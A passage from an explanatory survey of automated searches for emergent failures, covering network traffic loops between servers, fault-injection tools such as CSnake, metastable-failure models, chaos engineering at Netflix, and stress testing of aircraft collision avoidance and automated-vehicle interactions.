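because B's reply is then the same type of message that prompted A in the first place. Longer loops are possible as well. In one of the paper's illustrations, the first server answers type 1 with type 2, and type 3 with type 4. The second answers type 2 with type 3, and type 4 with type 1. Together they go round 1, 2, 3, 4 and back to 1. Neither server would loop with a copy of itself, so its developer could test two copies together and find nothing.

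Testing every pair directly was out of the question. About 1.37 million servers for DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, replied to the researchers. They form more than 900 billion pairs. Pan and colleagues instead learned how each server responded on its own and worked out the loops from that:

1. They wrote a small set of test messages for each protocol and sent them to known servers.
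2. They grouped the replies by meaning. Nearly 328,000 distinct DNS replies came down to 90 common types.
3. They sent a few examples of each type to all the servers and recorded the responses.
4. They drew a graph of which types led to which, and a program searched it for cycles of up to four steps. This took less than ten seconds.
5. They tested a random sample of the predicted pairs.

In the last step, the researchers relayed messages between the two servers through their own machine. The machine kept the traffic slow and stopped once a pair had exchanged just over 25 messages, which the researchers counted as a confirmed loop.

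They did this for DNS, the clock-setting protocol NTP and the file-transfer protocol TFTP. They also studied six older protocols that do not distinguish requests from replies. For those, they skipped the graph, assumed that any two servers could loop and tested a sample.

| Protocol | Servers that might loop | Sampled pairs that did | Estimated servers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | 140,334 | 70.1% | 98,374 |
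| NTP | 86,469 | 95.2% | 82,318 |
| TFTP | 22,518 | 84.5% | 19,027 |
| Six older protocols | about 123,600 | 78.1% | about 96,500 |

The total is about 296,000 servers. Those running the first three protocols were spread over 7,318 separately run networks. The total may be somewhat low. The researchers multiplied the number of servers by the share of pairs that looped, but a pair doesn't loop if either server has gone offline, which happened often with DNS. They also ignored rare types of reply and wrote the test messages by hand, so they will have missed some loops.

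The estimate of how many DNS pairs can loop is less certain. In the two largest groups of DNS loops, many replies apparently came from censorship equipment at a country's border instead of the servers. Two servers inside that country might never loop, because traffic between them does not cross the border. Excluding such pairs, these groups still contained about 811 million possible pairs.

Disclosure began in December 2023. According to NCSC Ireland's *Loop Denial-of-Service (DoS) Report*, the Shadowserver Foundation, which reports security problems to network operators, issued a one-off list of affected machines on 19 December. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, began notifying vendors in January and went public on 19 March 2024. Its *Implementations of UDP-based application protocols are vulnerable to network loops* (2024) lists 20 vendors and projects, of which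 six had affected products, three did not, and 11 had an unknown status. Some of the affected products were so old that their makers no longer supported them.

The researchers could not identify the product for about 80% of the vulnerable systems, according to their advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek. They could tell that a machine would loop without knowing who had written its software. According to CISPA's *Loop DoS* announcement, the researchers did not know of any attack that had used the loops.

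### How much the loop study achieved

Some of the results were rediscoveries. Engineers had known about a loop in NTP software since 2009, and Pan and colleagues think out-of-date copies of that software explain some of what they found. Loops in two of the older protocols had been publicly known since 1996.

Pan and colleagues also found new failures in their laboratory, where they got a DNS server and a TFTP server to loop with each other, although the two programs use different protocols. They did not look for loops of this kind on the internet, because unfamiliar messages might have crashed other people's machines.

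The DNS and TFTP loops between live servers come closest to the hardest level. The researchers could confirm them without the owners' cooperation because these servers answer anyone who contacts them. The researchers let owners opt out of the scans, and none asked to.

The study fits the definition of automated search because later messages came from earlier replies, but only the graph search was automatic in a strong sense. People wrote the first test messages and decided which differences between replies mattered. Pan and colleagues did not use AI agents. They mention fuzzing as a way to generate more messages in future, with precautions against crashing real servers.

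According to Pan and colleagues, most of the loops arose because servers replied to error messages or to other servers' responses, contrary to the standards for DNS, NTP and TFTP. Those are bugs, and fixing one server in a pair is enough to break the loop. The loops in the older protocols are closer to an emergent failure, because the servers follow their standards. But finding those loops hardly required a search, since anyone who read the standards could have predicted them.

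The researchers confirmed that loops occur, but not that they cause outages. A few dozen slow messages do no harm, and letting a loop run until something broke would have been wrong. The claim that loops could overload a network is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation.

Even so, this may be the clearest case so far of a largely systematic search finding new failures between independently owned machines.

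### What a pairwise test leaves out

The web and traffic-loop studies shared three advantages. The protocols were public, so researchers knew what a valid message looked like. They could install the software themselves or contact servers that already ran it. The failure showed up between two machines, as a disagreement or an endless exchange, so researchers did not need to know how the whole internet was supposed to behave.

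Many of the failures described earlier involve more than two parties. Removing any one of the three networks whose routes never settle lets the other two settle at once, so testing every pair would find no fault. Testing every group of three soon becomes impractical, since the 1.37 million DNS servers that replied form more than 400 quadrillion such groups. Pan and colleagues could stop at pairs because each server replies to the apparent sender, which keeps a loop between two machines. Conflicts between routing policies can involve more than two networks, and networks often keep their policies private.

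Fuzzing loses its other advantages when the systems involve physical processes. Researchers can't download a substation or a train as they can a web server, and manufacturers may not publish how their equipment responds to a disturbance. The parts also affect one another through voltage and frequency, which depend on everything connected to the grid at the time. No single message passed between the line in Virginia and the data centres that disconnected, so there was no message for two programs to interpret differently.

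Timing can cause failures even when all the parts are software. The loop graph assumes that a server always gives the same type of reply to the same type of message. This is roughly true for many error messages, although some DNS servers may have changed their answers between tests. The assumption works badly for an overloaded service, whose response depends on how many requests are waiting. The routers at Berkeley took hours to synchronise, and a retry storm may start only if a surge lasts long enough. To find such failures, a tester has to vary delays and load while the parts run together, which is the purpose of fault injection.

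## Fault injection and self-sustaining cascades in software

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors or delays in a test system to see whether it copes. A tester might crash a server, slow down a piece of code or make a request fail. These faults trigger timeouts, retries and recovery routines that seldom run in normal operation but keep many metastable failures going. However, one injected fault rarely sets off such a failure, because each step of the failure may need conditions that no single test provides.

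### The Amazon failure of July 2024

On 30 July 2024, several AWS products in northern Virginia became slow or returned errors for almost seven hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* (2024) traces the problem to one group of servers in Kinesis, a service that collects streams of data and passes them on. Kinesis divides its work into units called shards. A management program spreads the shards across the servers and moves them when a server goes out of service.

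That morning AWS began a routine software update, which took servers in the group out of service and brought them back. The management program moved their shards to other servers, balancing the load mainly by the amount of data. This group had an unusually large number of shards with very little data, so the program put a great many of them on a few servers.

The crowded servers could still do their main work, but their regular status reports, which covered every shard they held, became so long that they arrived late. So the management program classified healthy servers as failed and moved their shards elsewhere. The burst of moves overloaded a component that sets up secure connections, and requests started to fail.

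*CSNAKE* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes the same failure as a loop in which the servers that took over the shards also sent oversized reports, so the program removed them too. AWS's account mentions a spike in moves but does not explicitly describe this cycle, and it gives the connection component a larger role.

Amazon owned all these parts, so the failure involved other owners only through its effects on them. For example, customers of the security company Panther had trouble logging in, according to Panther's *AWS US-EAST-1 outage* (2024). AWS had tested the management program extensively, and it had run for months on other groups of servers, but none of those groups had this mix of shards.

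### Why a single fault is seldom enough

The loop had two steps, each with its own condition. Losing a server made the distribution lopsided only because there were many shards with little traffic. The lopsided distribution then led to the loss of another server only because enough shards landed in one place to delay the reports. Qian and colleagues argue that crashing a server would have been enough to expose the failure in a test that met both conditions. But a tester who does not yet know about the failure has no reason to write that test.

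Suppose that one test in 100 meets the first condition, one in 100 meets the second, and the two are unrelated. Then only about one test in 10,000 meets both, and a large project may have just a few thousand tests. But it probably has dozens that meet one condition or the other. CSnake, the tool that Qian and colleagues built, therefore looks for each step in a different test and then joins the steps, a method they call "causal stitching".

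### Joining cause and effect across tests

CSnake injects three kinds of fault. It can trigger an error that the code is able to raise, add a delay inside a loop, or reverse the answer of a yes-or-no health check, so that a working server appears to have failed. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run an existing test without any fault, and record which errors occur and how many times each loop repeats.
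2. Run the same test again with one fault injected.
3. Compare the two runs. An error that occurs only with the fault, or a loop that repeats more often, counts as an effect of the fault.
4. If the effect seen in one test is the same as the fault injected in another, join the two into a chain.
5. Report any chain that leads back to its starting point.

CSnake compares each run with a fault to a run without it, because some errors would have occurred anyway. It does each run five times, since timing varies, and uses a statistical test to decide whether a loop repeated more often with the fault. The threshold is lenient (a p-value of 0.1), so chance variation will sometimes look like an effect.

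One of the failures it found was in HDFS, which stores files as blocks spread over many servers. These servers report changes in their blocks to a central server. An operator can set a minimum interval between reports, but after a failed report HDFS ignored the interval and retried at the reporting server's next routine check-in.

In a test with over 5,000 blocks, CSnake slowed down the processing of reports, and some reports failed. The number of reports did not rise, because this test set no minimum interval between reports and the servers already reported at every check-in. In another test, which did set an interval, the number of reports rose when CSnake made a report fail. That test had only eight blocks, so slow processing was unlikely to make a report fail.

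Together, the two tests suggest a cycle in which slow processing makes reports fail, failed reports lead to more reports, and more reports slow down processing. CSnake never ran the whole cycle, but inferred the last step from extra iterations of a loop in the code, which it treats as a sign of extra delay.

### Checking that the steps are compatible

Joining results from separate tests can produce a chain that could never happen. If one step occurs only when a setting is on, and the next only when it is off, no real system can go through both. In principle, a tool could collect the conditions c₁ for the first step and c₂ for the second, and check that both can hold at once:

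c₁ ∧ c₂ is satisfiable

This would be slow for large programs, so CSnake makes a rougher check around the fault that the two steps share. It compares which way the code branched in the surrounding loop or function, and which two function calls led there. If these match, it assumes the tests are compatible.

A failure in the database HBase shows how much this check leaves out. HBase divides its tables into regions and assigns them to servers. CSnake joined results from three tests:

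- In a test that created many tables, an added delay made some assignments fail.
- In a test with three servers, a failed assignment left too few servers for the program that decides where regions go.
- In a test with five servers, a false report of too few servers led to more attempts at assignment.

In a real cluster, the extra attempts would add to the load that had made assignments fail. But the second result depended on having only three servers, while the third came from a test with five, and a check of the nearby code does not compare cluster sizes. The chain was sound in this case, and HBase's developers confirmed the failure. Qian and colleagues saw no contradictory chains among the cycles CSnake reported, though they accept that CSnake could produce them.

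### Spending a limited number of experiments

Trying every fault in every test would take far too long. In the older of the two HDFS versions that Qian and colleagues studied, CSnake identified 5,153 places to inject a fault, and the software came with 2,674 tests. That makes up to 13.8 million combinations. CSnake's budget is four experiments per place, or about 20,600 in this case, before repeats. It spends them in three phases:

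1. A quarter of the budget goes on injecting each fault once. CSnake uses the test that covers the most code among those that reach the fault, and then groups faults that had similar effects.
2. Half is shared equally among the groups. Each time, CSnake picks a fault from the group at random and injects it into a new test.
3. The last quarter favours groups whose effects varied the most, because varied effects suggest that they depend on particular conditions.

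When CSnake compares effects, it gives less weight to those that turn up everywhere. The weight of an effect f is

log((1 + N) / (1 + N_f))

where N is the number of experiments and N_f is the number in which f appeared. An effect that appeared in every experiment has a weight of log 1, which is zero. For the last phase, CSnake scores the similarity of each group's effects as S, between 0 and 1, and gives the group a weight of 1 − S. No weight falls below 0.01, so even a group with identical effects keeps some chance of another experiment.

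The search for cycles starts from single cause-and-effect links and extends them into chains by adding compatible links. At each length it keeps only the five million most promising chains, again favouring varied effects. This makes the search manageable, but it could discard a chain that would later have formed a cycle.

### What CSnake found

Qian and colleagues report 15 new self-sustaining cascades in five targets. The targets covered four open-source products, since two were versions of HDFS. Developers had confirmed five of the cascades and fixed two. Many of the 15 involved retries or recovery routines.

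Most of CSnake's reports were false alarms. It groups cycles that probably share a cause, and the table counts these groups. The researchers themselves judged what was "genuine".

| Target | Groups reported | Genuine | Groups with at most one delay | Genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDFS 2.10.2 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| HDFS 3.4.1 | 36 | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| HBase 2.6.0 | 24 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Flink 1.20.0 | 35 | 2 | 17 | 2 |
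| Ozone 1.4.0 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 121 | 17 | 54 | 16 |

The total of 17 includes two failures that CSnake found in both versions of HDFS. About 86% of the groups were false alarms. Allowing at most one injected delay per cycle reduced the share of false alarms to 70% and lost only one genuine group.

Many of the false alarms were real slowdowns that developers already knew about and accepted, such as heavy reading and heavy writing competing for the same servers. In other false alarms, a loop repeated more often but caused no delay. Qian and colleagues found that both kinds were fairly easy to dismiss by hand, but only for someone who knows the system well.

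Simpler methods found fewer of the 15 failures. Injecting one fault and watching whether it eventually caused the same fault again would have found four. Choosing the same number of experiments at random, but still joining their results, found seven. So joining results seems to help even without carefully allocating experiments, and careful allocation roughly doubles the number of failures found.

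Jepsen and Blockade, two tools that disrupt distributed systems from outside, found none of the failures. This comparison is weaker because Qian and colleagues ran Jepsen only on Flink and Blockade only on Ozone, using existing test cases, and those two systems account for only five of the 15 failures.

CSnake's recording of what the code does made tests take nearly three times as long on average. But two graduate students who had never used CSnake each set it up on a new system within half a day.

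### Crossing components but not owners

Qian and colleagues could not try CSnake on the Amazon failure that motivated it, because they had neither the source code nor the tests. The HBase failure is similar, but it does not show that CSnake would have caught the Amazon one. CSnake would have needed one test with many low-traffic shards and another with enough shards on one server to delay the reports, and only Amazon could know whether it had such tests.

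CSnake can link faults in different components. Qian and colleagues say it could link faults in HBase to faults in HDFS, where HBase stores its data, if someone has tests that run both. But whoever runs those tests has the code of both programs and controls both. When the programs belong to two different companies, usually nobody has that access and control.

The 15 cascades are a substantial result and count as unknown failures in test systems, but not all of them are emergent failures in the strict sense. For example, HDFS ignored a setting it should have applied, which is a bug its developers could fix without consulting anyone else.

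### Predicting overload from a model

Modeling a service requires less access than CSnake does, because the engineer doesn't need the code. To predict whether a service can get stuck in overload, the engineer mostly needs to know how fast requests arrive, how fast the service handles them, how long clients wait and how often they retry.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a server that can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. In a simulation, the load rose to 15 requests per second for ten minutes and then returned to normal. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but never recovered when the queue had room for 150.

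Most of the difference comes from how long a full queue takes to clear. A queue of 150 requests takes 15 seconds, which is longer than clients wait, but a queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, define being stuck more precisely. Their model tracks the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting to retry, and assigns a rate to every possible change. A service is metastable if it soon becomes either nearly idle or nearly full from any other state, but takes far longer to pass between those two. The time to pass between them is roughly

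1 / λ₂

where λ₂ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the matrix of rates, with its sign reversed. A value of λ₂ close to zero is therefore a warning. In a model of two linked servers, inspired by a real service, a plot of the dynamics looked stable at first glance. But the model needed about 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, to settle into its long-run behaviour.

This kind of model takes seconds to run, while a detailed simulation takes minutes and an emulation on real cloud servers takes hours. Isaacs and colleagues use the quick model to pick out risky settings and the slower methods to check them. They doubt that testing alone could find metastable failures, because there are too many combinations of settings and patterns of arriving requests. Isaacs reported in *Analysis for Better Resilience* (2026) that AWS had been working on its services' vulnerability to these failures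 for a couple of years.

The predictions can be wrong because the model leaves something out. In the emulation of the example above, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher than in the simulation, and Isaacs and colleagues did not yet know why. They also say that a prediction has little practical value to operators until a test on the real system confirms it. They cite the July 2024 outage as an example of a metastable failure, but a model of queues would probably have predicted it only if someone had thought to include the length of the status reports.

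Farahbakhsh and colleagues give a more extreme example that depends on temperature, which few designers would include in a model of their software. An air-conditioning failure overheated a server, and a temperature-control program put the server to sleep. The load balancer then treated it as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot.

Their answer is to design systems that recover even from loops nobody has identified. At the gaming platform whose active servers kept oscillating in number, a management program put unresponsive servers to sleep and woke others to replace them. Sleep took effect at once but waking took longer, so the remaining servers became overloaded and stopped responding as well. Farahbakhsh and colleagues redesigned the program to wait before putting a server to sleep. If waking takes time w and the program considers a server unresponsive after time T, they prove that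 the cluster recovers when the wait d satisfies

d > w + T

The proof holds regardless of why servers stop responding, but it assumes that the overload ends as soon as enough servers are awake. In a real cluster, a backlog of work might prolong the overload.

Models can cover services with different owners more easily than CSnake can, since a few numbers about another company's service may be enough. Isaacs and colleagues simulated up to three services that depend on one another. But they worked with AWS's own services, and an outsider might have to guess another company's timeouts and retry limits.

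### Experiments on live services

Chaos engineering means injecting faults into a service while customers are using it. This avoids the risk that a model or test system leaves out something important. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how the video service Netflix did it.

One example is the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Netflix expects people to be able to watch videos even if this service fails. An experiment tests this by making the service fail for a random 1% of users and comparing them with another 1% for whom everything works normally. The oracle is mainly the number of videos that start successfully in each group. Like CSnake, the experiment compares what happens with and without the fault, but the requests come from real viewers instead of a test.

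Netflix also automated the choice of experiments. A program ranked the connections between services, giving priority to those that many requests used and those with more retries, and ran only the experiments it rated as safe. The experiments revealed wrongly set timeouts and services that were more critical than their owners had intended. In one case, a delay of about 0.9 seconds tied up all the threads available for a task, because the timeout was too long for so few threads.

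To limit the possible harm, Netflix ran experiments only during office hours, affected at most 5% of traffic in a region, and stopped automatically if too many users had problems. These limits also restrict what the experiments can find. A retry storm that develops only when most users retry at once would probably not appear when 1% do. A larger experiment would be more realistic, but also more likely to cause an outage.

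Some failures went undetected for other reasons. One experiment showed that Netflix could cope when a particular service returned errors. But in a real incident, all of that service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them, a condition the tool could not simulate. A fault that affected only one brand of television could also go unnoticed in the overall count of videos started.

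Different teams owned Netflix's services, but they all worked for one company, which could approve and stop experiments. Netflix ran on Amazon's cloud, which Basiri and colleagues treat as outside the system they were testing. Their experiments could show how Netflix would respond if Amazon's servers slowed down, but not how Amazon's systems would respond to Netflix.

### Language models in fault injection and diagnosis

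Language models can write faults that no one has listed in advance. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared faults written by a language model with those from a rule-based tool in OpenStack, an open-source cloud platform. The model's faults led to a wider range of failures. But the rule-based tool's faults were easier to control and repeat, and they caused more failures that spread from one part of the system to another. That spread probably matters more than variety for finding cascades.

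AI agents have also tried to diagnose injected failures. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems in which an agent has to explain and repair a fault in a running system. In one metastable failure, programs waited only 50 milliseconds for a response and could retry 30 times, so a brief strain on the processors set off a lasting retry storm.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They reliably found the part of the problem that was visible in the application's settings and records. But in the metastable failures, no agent identified both parts whose interaction kept the overload going. In one run, an agent found the shortage of resources and then dismissed the application's role as a side effect.

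Stronger models have come out since, so this result may be out of date. Still, these agents had an easier task than prediction, because the failure was already under way and they could examine its symptoms. They also repaired 22% to 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, sometimes by applying a familiar remedy and sometimes by trying things until one worked. An agent that gets a service running again has not necessarily found the interaction that broke it.

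## Stress-testing interacting controllers in aircraft and vehicles

Aircraft and cars have controllers, which are programs that steer them in response to sensor measurements. When two of these machines meet, each one's actions change what the other measures. Automated search has found dangerous interactions between controllers in simulation, including some that the engineers did not know about. The search was easier because the researchers could run all the controllers together and because a collision is easy to recognise as a failure.

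### Searching for the likeliest failure

Almost any simulated aircraft will crash if another pilot does something extreme enough, so finding a crash is not very informative. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. A disturbance is anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn.

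Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The program acts as an adversary. At each time step it chooses a disturbance x, the simulator moves from its current state s to the next one, and the program receives a reward:

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far it was from failing
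- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of that disturbance in that state

The logarithms steer the program toward plausible failures. Adding the logarithms of several likelihoods gives the logarithm of their product, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most likely failure. For example, two slightly unusual turns with a probability of 1 in 10 each (1 in 100 together) earn a higher total reward than a single turn with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

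The penalty d helps the search as code coverage helps a fuzzer, because it distinguishes a near miss from a wide one. The bonus has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than a safe run. Once the program has found a failure, it can improve its score only by finding a likelier one, not a more severe one.

The researchers received the aircraft system as a compiled program and could not read or set its internal state. Their search therefore chose seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the search can return to any moment by replaying them. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that a search using seeds doesn't have to explicitly control every part of a complicated simulator.

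The search builds a tree of the seeds it has tried. When it returns to a point s in the tree, it either tries a new seed or picks the known seed x with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Q is the average reward that has followed this choice so far. N(s) is the number of visits to the point, and N(s, x) is the number of times the search chose that seed there. The second term is larger for seeds that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the term's weight. The search therefore concentrates on promising sequences without abandoning the others too early.

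### Near-collisions with ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed the collision-avoidance system ACAS X to replace TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Aircraft also exchange messages so that two of them do not both climb or both descend to avoid each other. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes as part of the ACAS X validation team. They counted a failure whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

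The researchers first simulated 100 encounters between two aircraft, using a statistical model built from US radar data. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search controlled how they flew otherwise. With 2,000 iterations per encounter, it found near-collisions in 18 of the 100. The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the search then made things worse, so the 18% rate is not an estimate of the risk in real flights.

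In one encounter, ACAS X instructed a pilot flying above another aircraft to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below, towards the other aircraft. ACAS X then reversed its instruction, but too late to prevent a near-collision. Nothing had broken, and the pilot had done what the designers expected, so this comes close to an emergent failure. Other near-collisions required behaviour that Lee and colleagues consider extremely rare, such as a sudden climb towards a passing aircraft.

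They also simulated 100 encounters between three aircraft converging on one point and found near-collisions in 25. In some of these, ACAS X gave all three aircraft the same climb rate to follow, so they came together without gaining any vertical separation. This happened because the aircraft coordinate in pairs. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two stays level while they climb or descend around it. Here all three received conflicting messages, which a test with two aircraft could not have revealed.

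The search did much better than random sampling. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. The search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none. An earlier paper by Lee, Kochenderfer and Mengshoel also reported a clear advantage, both in finding failures and in finding likely ones. But plain random sampling is a weak baseline when failures are this rare. Methods that steer the sampling towards rare events would have been a harder test.

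Lee and colleagues reported their results to the ACAS X developers, who already knew about the three-aircraft problem. The rediscovery was still useful because the teams behind both ACAS X and TCAS were working on the problem. ACAS X could intervene earlier to handle the sudden manoeuvres, but it would then give pilots more unnecessary alerts, which might do more harm than good.

The researchers also looked for encounters that ACAS X handled worse than TCAS. They ran two simulators on the same seeds, one for each system, and rewarded the search when ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They kept the ten best sequences from each of 2,700 starting encounters, 27,000 in all. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of them. When they searched for the opposite outcome, TCAS alone failed in 39. ACAS X failed partly because it tends to alert later, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are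 climbing or descending fast.

### One standard for many airlines

Two aircraft from different airlines pass Maier's two tests for a system of systems, because each can fly without the other and separate companies manage them. But their collision-avoidance software is not independent in this way, because one agency developed it, one standard defines it, and its designers meant the copies to work together. The FAA could give researchers the software for every aircraft in an encounter, and a change to the standard can eventually reach all the airlines.

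The remaining independence is mostly among the pilots, who work for different employers and decide how to fly. Lee and colleagues treated those decisions as random disturbances and gave every aircraft in an encounter the same system, so their search tested one design against unpredictable pilots rather than against another owner's design. They never tested an aircraft with ACAS X against one with TCAS, although such encounters are bound to happen while airlines replace TCAS. A mixed encounter would have been closer to the problem of independent owners, and the researchers had both programs.

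### Driving features that work alone

In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) looked for similar problems inside a single car. They tested two versions of a self-driving system from the company IEE. The system had four features: keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, obeying traffic signs, braking for pedestrians and braking for other obstacles. These features can send conflicting commands, for example when the first accelerates to follow the car ahead just as a pedestrian steps into the road. Another component selects which command reaches the brakes, throttle and steering.

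Under their unusually precise oracle, a test reveals an interaction failure if the complete system breaks a safety requirement, but the feature responsible for that requirement does not break it when run alone in the same situation. This is nearly the definition of an emergent failure, in a form a program can check. To use it, a tester must be able to run the features both separately and together.

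The search varied the positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, and also the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. It kept the most promising tests, combined and altered them, and repeated this for up to 12 hours. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared three ways of deciding which tests were promising, running each 20 times on both versions.

| What guided the search | Average failures found, version 1 | Average failures found, version 2 |
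|---|---|---|
| Reaching every branch of the component that chooses between commands | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus coming close to breaking a safety requirement | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both of these, plus coming close to an unsafe override of one feature by another | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three approaches reached every branch, so full code coverage was not enough to expose the interactions. Guiding the search with a description of harmful interactions helped much more.

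The researchers showed IEE's engineers four randomly chosen failures. The engineers had not known about them, agreed that interactions had caused all four, and saw ways to change the rules to prevent them. These were therefore previously unknown failures in a test system, which is a stronger result than the three-aircraft rediscovery. But one company controlled all four features and could fix the problem by itself. The simulations also included only one pedestrian and one other car, so they could not show conflicts involving more road users.

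### Several automated cars on one road

Most tests of automated cars put one car among scripted vehicles that follow a fixed path or a simple rule. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, show why this can miss accidents. In their example, an automated car avoids a scripted vehicle. When a second automated car replaces the scripted vehicle and keeps its start and destination, the two automated cars react to each other and collide.

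EVITA varies where the cars start, how fast they are going, where they are heading and when traffic lights change. It counts an interaction when a car changes its planned path, probably because of something nearby. The search favours scenarios with few cars, many interactions, and interactions unlike those in earlier scenarios. Its main competitor, DoppelTest, searches directly for collisions and broken traffic rules.

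On Baidu's Apollo driving software, EVITA produced 53 collisions of 14 types, compared with 30 collisions of four types for DoppelTest. The types differ in point of impact, speed and angle. On FrenetiX, an open-source path planner, EVITA found more types of collision on all five road maps and more collisions in total on four of them. All of these collisions were simulated, and several may come from the same fault.

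Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit this conclusion. On Apollo, however, DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but far fewer types of collision, so EVITA's advantage there must have come at least partly from something other than the variety of interactions.

DoppelTest ran the same driving software on every car in a scenario. This gives a clear oracle because, according to its documentation, at least one copy of the tested software must be at fault in any collision, whereas a collision with a scripted vehicle might be the script's fault. But cars running identical software are a poor substitute for cars from competing manufacturers. Two copies follow the same rules about when to yield, while two different programs might each be designed on the assumption that the other car will yield.

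Language models have so far played a smaller part here than in software testing. EVITA and adaptive stress testing do not use them, but Cavaleri and colleagues mention work that uses them to turn collision reports into test scenarios. This could save engineers a lot of effort and give a search realistic starting points, though a simulator still has to determine what happens in each scenario. Scenarios drawn from collision reports also tend to resemble past accidents, and proposing an interaction that nobody has recorded would be harder.

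### Vehicle platoons

A platoon is a group of vehicles that drive close together to save fuel and road space. The vehicles exchange messages to join two platoons, split one, or let a vehicle leave. In *Pattern-based Analysis of Interaction Failures in Systems-of-Systems*, Hyun, Song and colleagues simulated 600 random 100-second scenarios, each with two to four platoons of two to six vehicles. They counted a scenario as a failure if fewer than 80% of the requested manoeuvres succeeded, and 258 of the 600 failed.

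A program then compared the messages in the failed runs and extracted sequences that several runs shared, even if other messages came in between. If one run contained messages A, B, C, D and another A, C, E, D, the shared sequence would be A, C, D. This produced three patterns, which the researchers divided by hand into seven failure scenarios. As far as they knew, nobody had reported these scenarios before.

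One of them begins when the leader of the front platoon splits it in two just as the platoon behind asks to join. The vehicle directly in front of the rear platoon now has a new leader, but the rear platoon keeps sending its request to the old one, which ignores or rejects it. Every vehicle follows the protocol, so the fault is in how the protocol handles two requests at once.

The study automated the analysis but, strictly speaking, not the search, because the results of earlier runs did not influence later ones. The oracle is also less convincing than a collision, because Hyun and colleagues had no established standard and chose the 80% threshold themselves. A later study, *An Empirical Study of Reliability Analysis for Platooning System-of-Systems*, raised the number of failure types to 16.

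Vehicle platoons are closer than ACAS X to the problem of separately owned systems. In *Context Mining-based Fault Analysis of Collaboration Failures in Cyber-Physical System-of-Systems*, Hyun (2023) points out that vehicles may come from different manufacturers, and that whoever designs the platoon protocol cannot inspect how each vehicle controls its speed and distance. Hyun's method therefore uses only the messages and the code of the shared protocol. It also found a previously unknown bug in a drone-swarm simulator that caused frequent drone collisions. The method is useful for diagnosing failures with limited access, but the experiments still needed a simulator that could run all the vehicles together.

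### Why these searches worked

The aircraft and car studies each had a simulator whose results engineers trusted enough to act on, and a physical event that counted as a failure no matter who owned the vehicles. Just as important, one organization could test all the relevant parts together. The FAA supplied the aircraft systems, IEE supplied the driving features, and Apollo is open to anyone, so none of the researchers had to persuade a second company to reveal how its controller worked.

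An accident at Munich airport shows what happens without those advantages. Sherry, Shortle and colleagues describe it in *Concept-of-Operations for Testing AI Systems* as an accident in which no component failed. The airport had moved a radio antenna that guides landing aircraft. In poor visibility, an air traffic controller tried to shorten a queue by letting one aircraft take off from the middle of the runway while a Boeing 777 was approaching. The 777's crew had decided to practise an automatic landing. The departing aircraft deflected the radio signal, the 777's landing system followed the deflected signal, and the 777 left the runway. After touchdown, the automation also prevented the crew from selecting a go-around.

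A search would have needed models of the antenna, the controller's procedures, the airline's practices and the aircraft's automation to find this in advance. The oracle would have been easy to define, but assembling the simulator would have required several organisations. Sherry and colleagues propose simulating such systems for as long as they are in use, because testing usually stops when a system enters service. Their proposal does not include results.

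Co-simulation might make it easier to combine parts with different owners. It connects separately built simulators and passes data between them as they run, so a manufacturer could in principle supply a sealed model without revealing its design. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to co-simulated ship systems. Adaptive stress testing suits sealed models because it needs only their inputs and outputs, as with ACAS X. Each owner would still have to agree to provide a model and keep it up to date.

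### When the simulator is wrong

An inaccurate simulator can hide failures that could happen in the real system and produce false ones. A search makes this second problem worse than random testing does, because it moves towards whatever earns a reward. If an error in the simulator makes collisions easier, the search will tend to find and exploit it. Someone then has to check each result against knowledge of the real system, as IEE's engineers did.

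The hidden failures are harder to deal with because the results give no sign of them. In the ACAS X tests, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so no amount of searching could have found a near-collision that depended on a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored an instruction.

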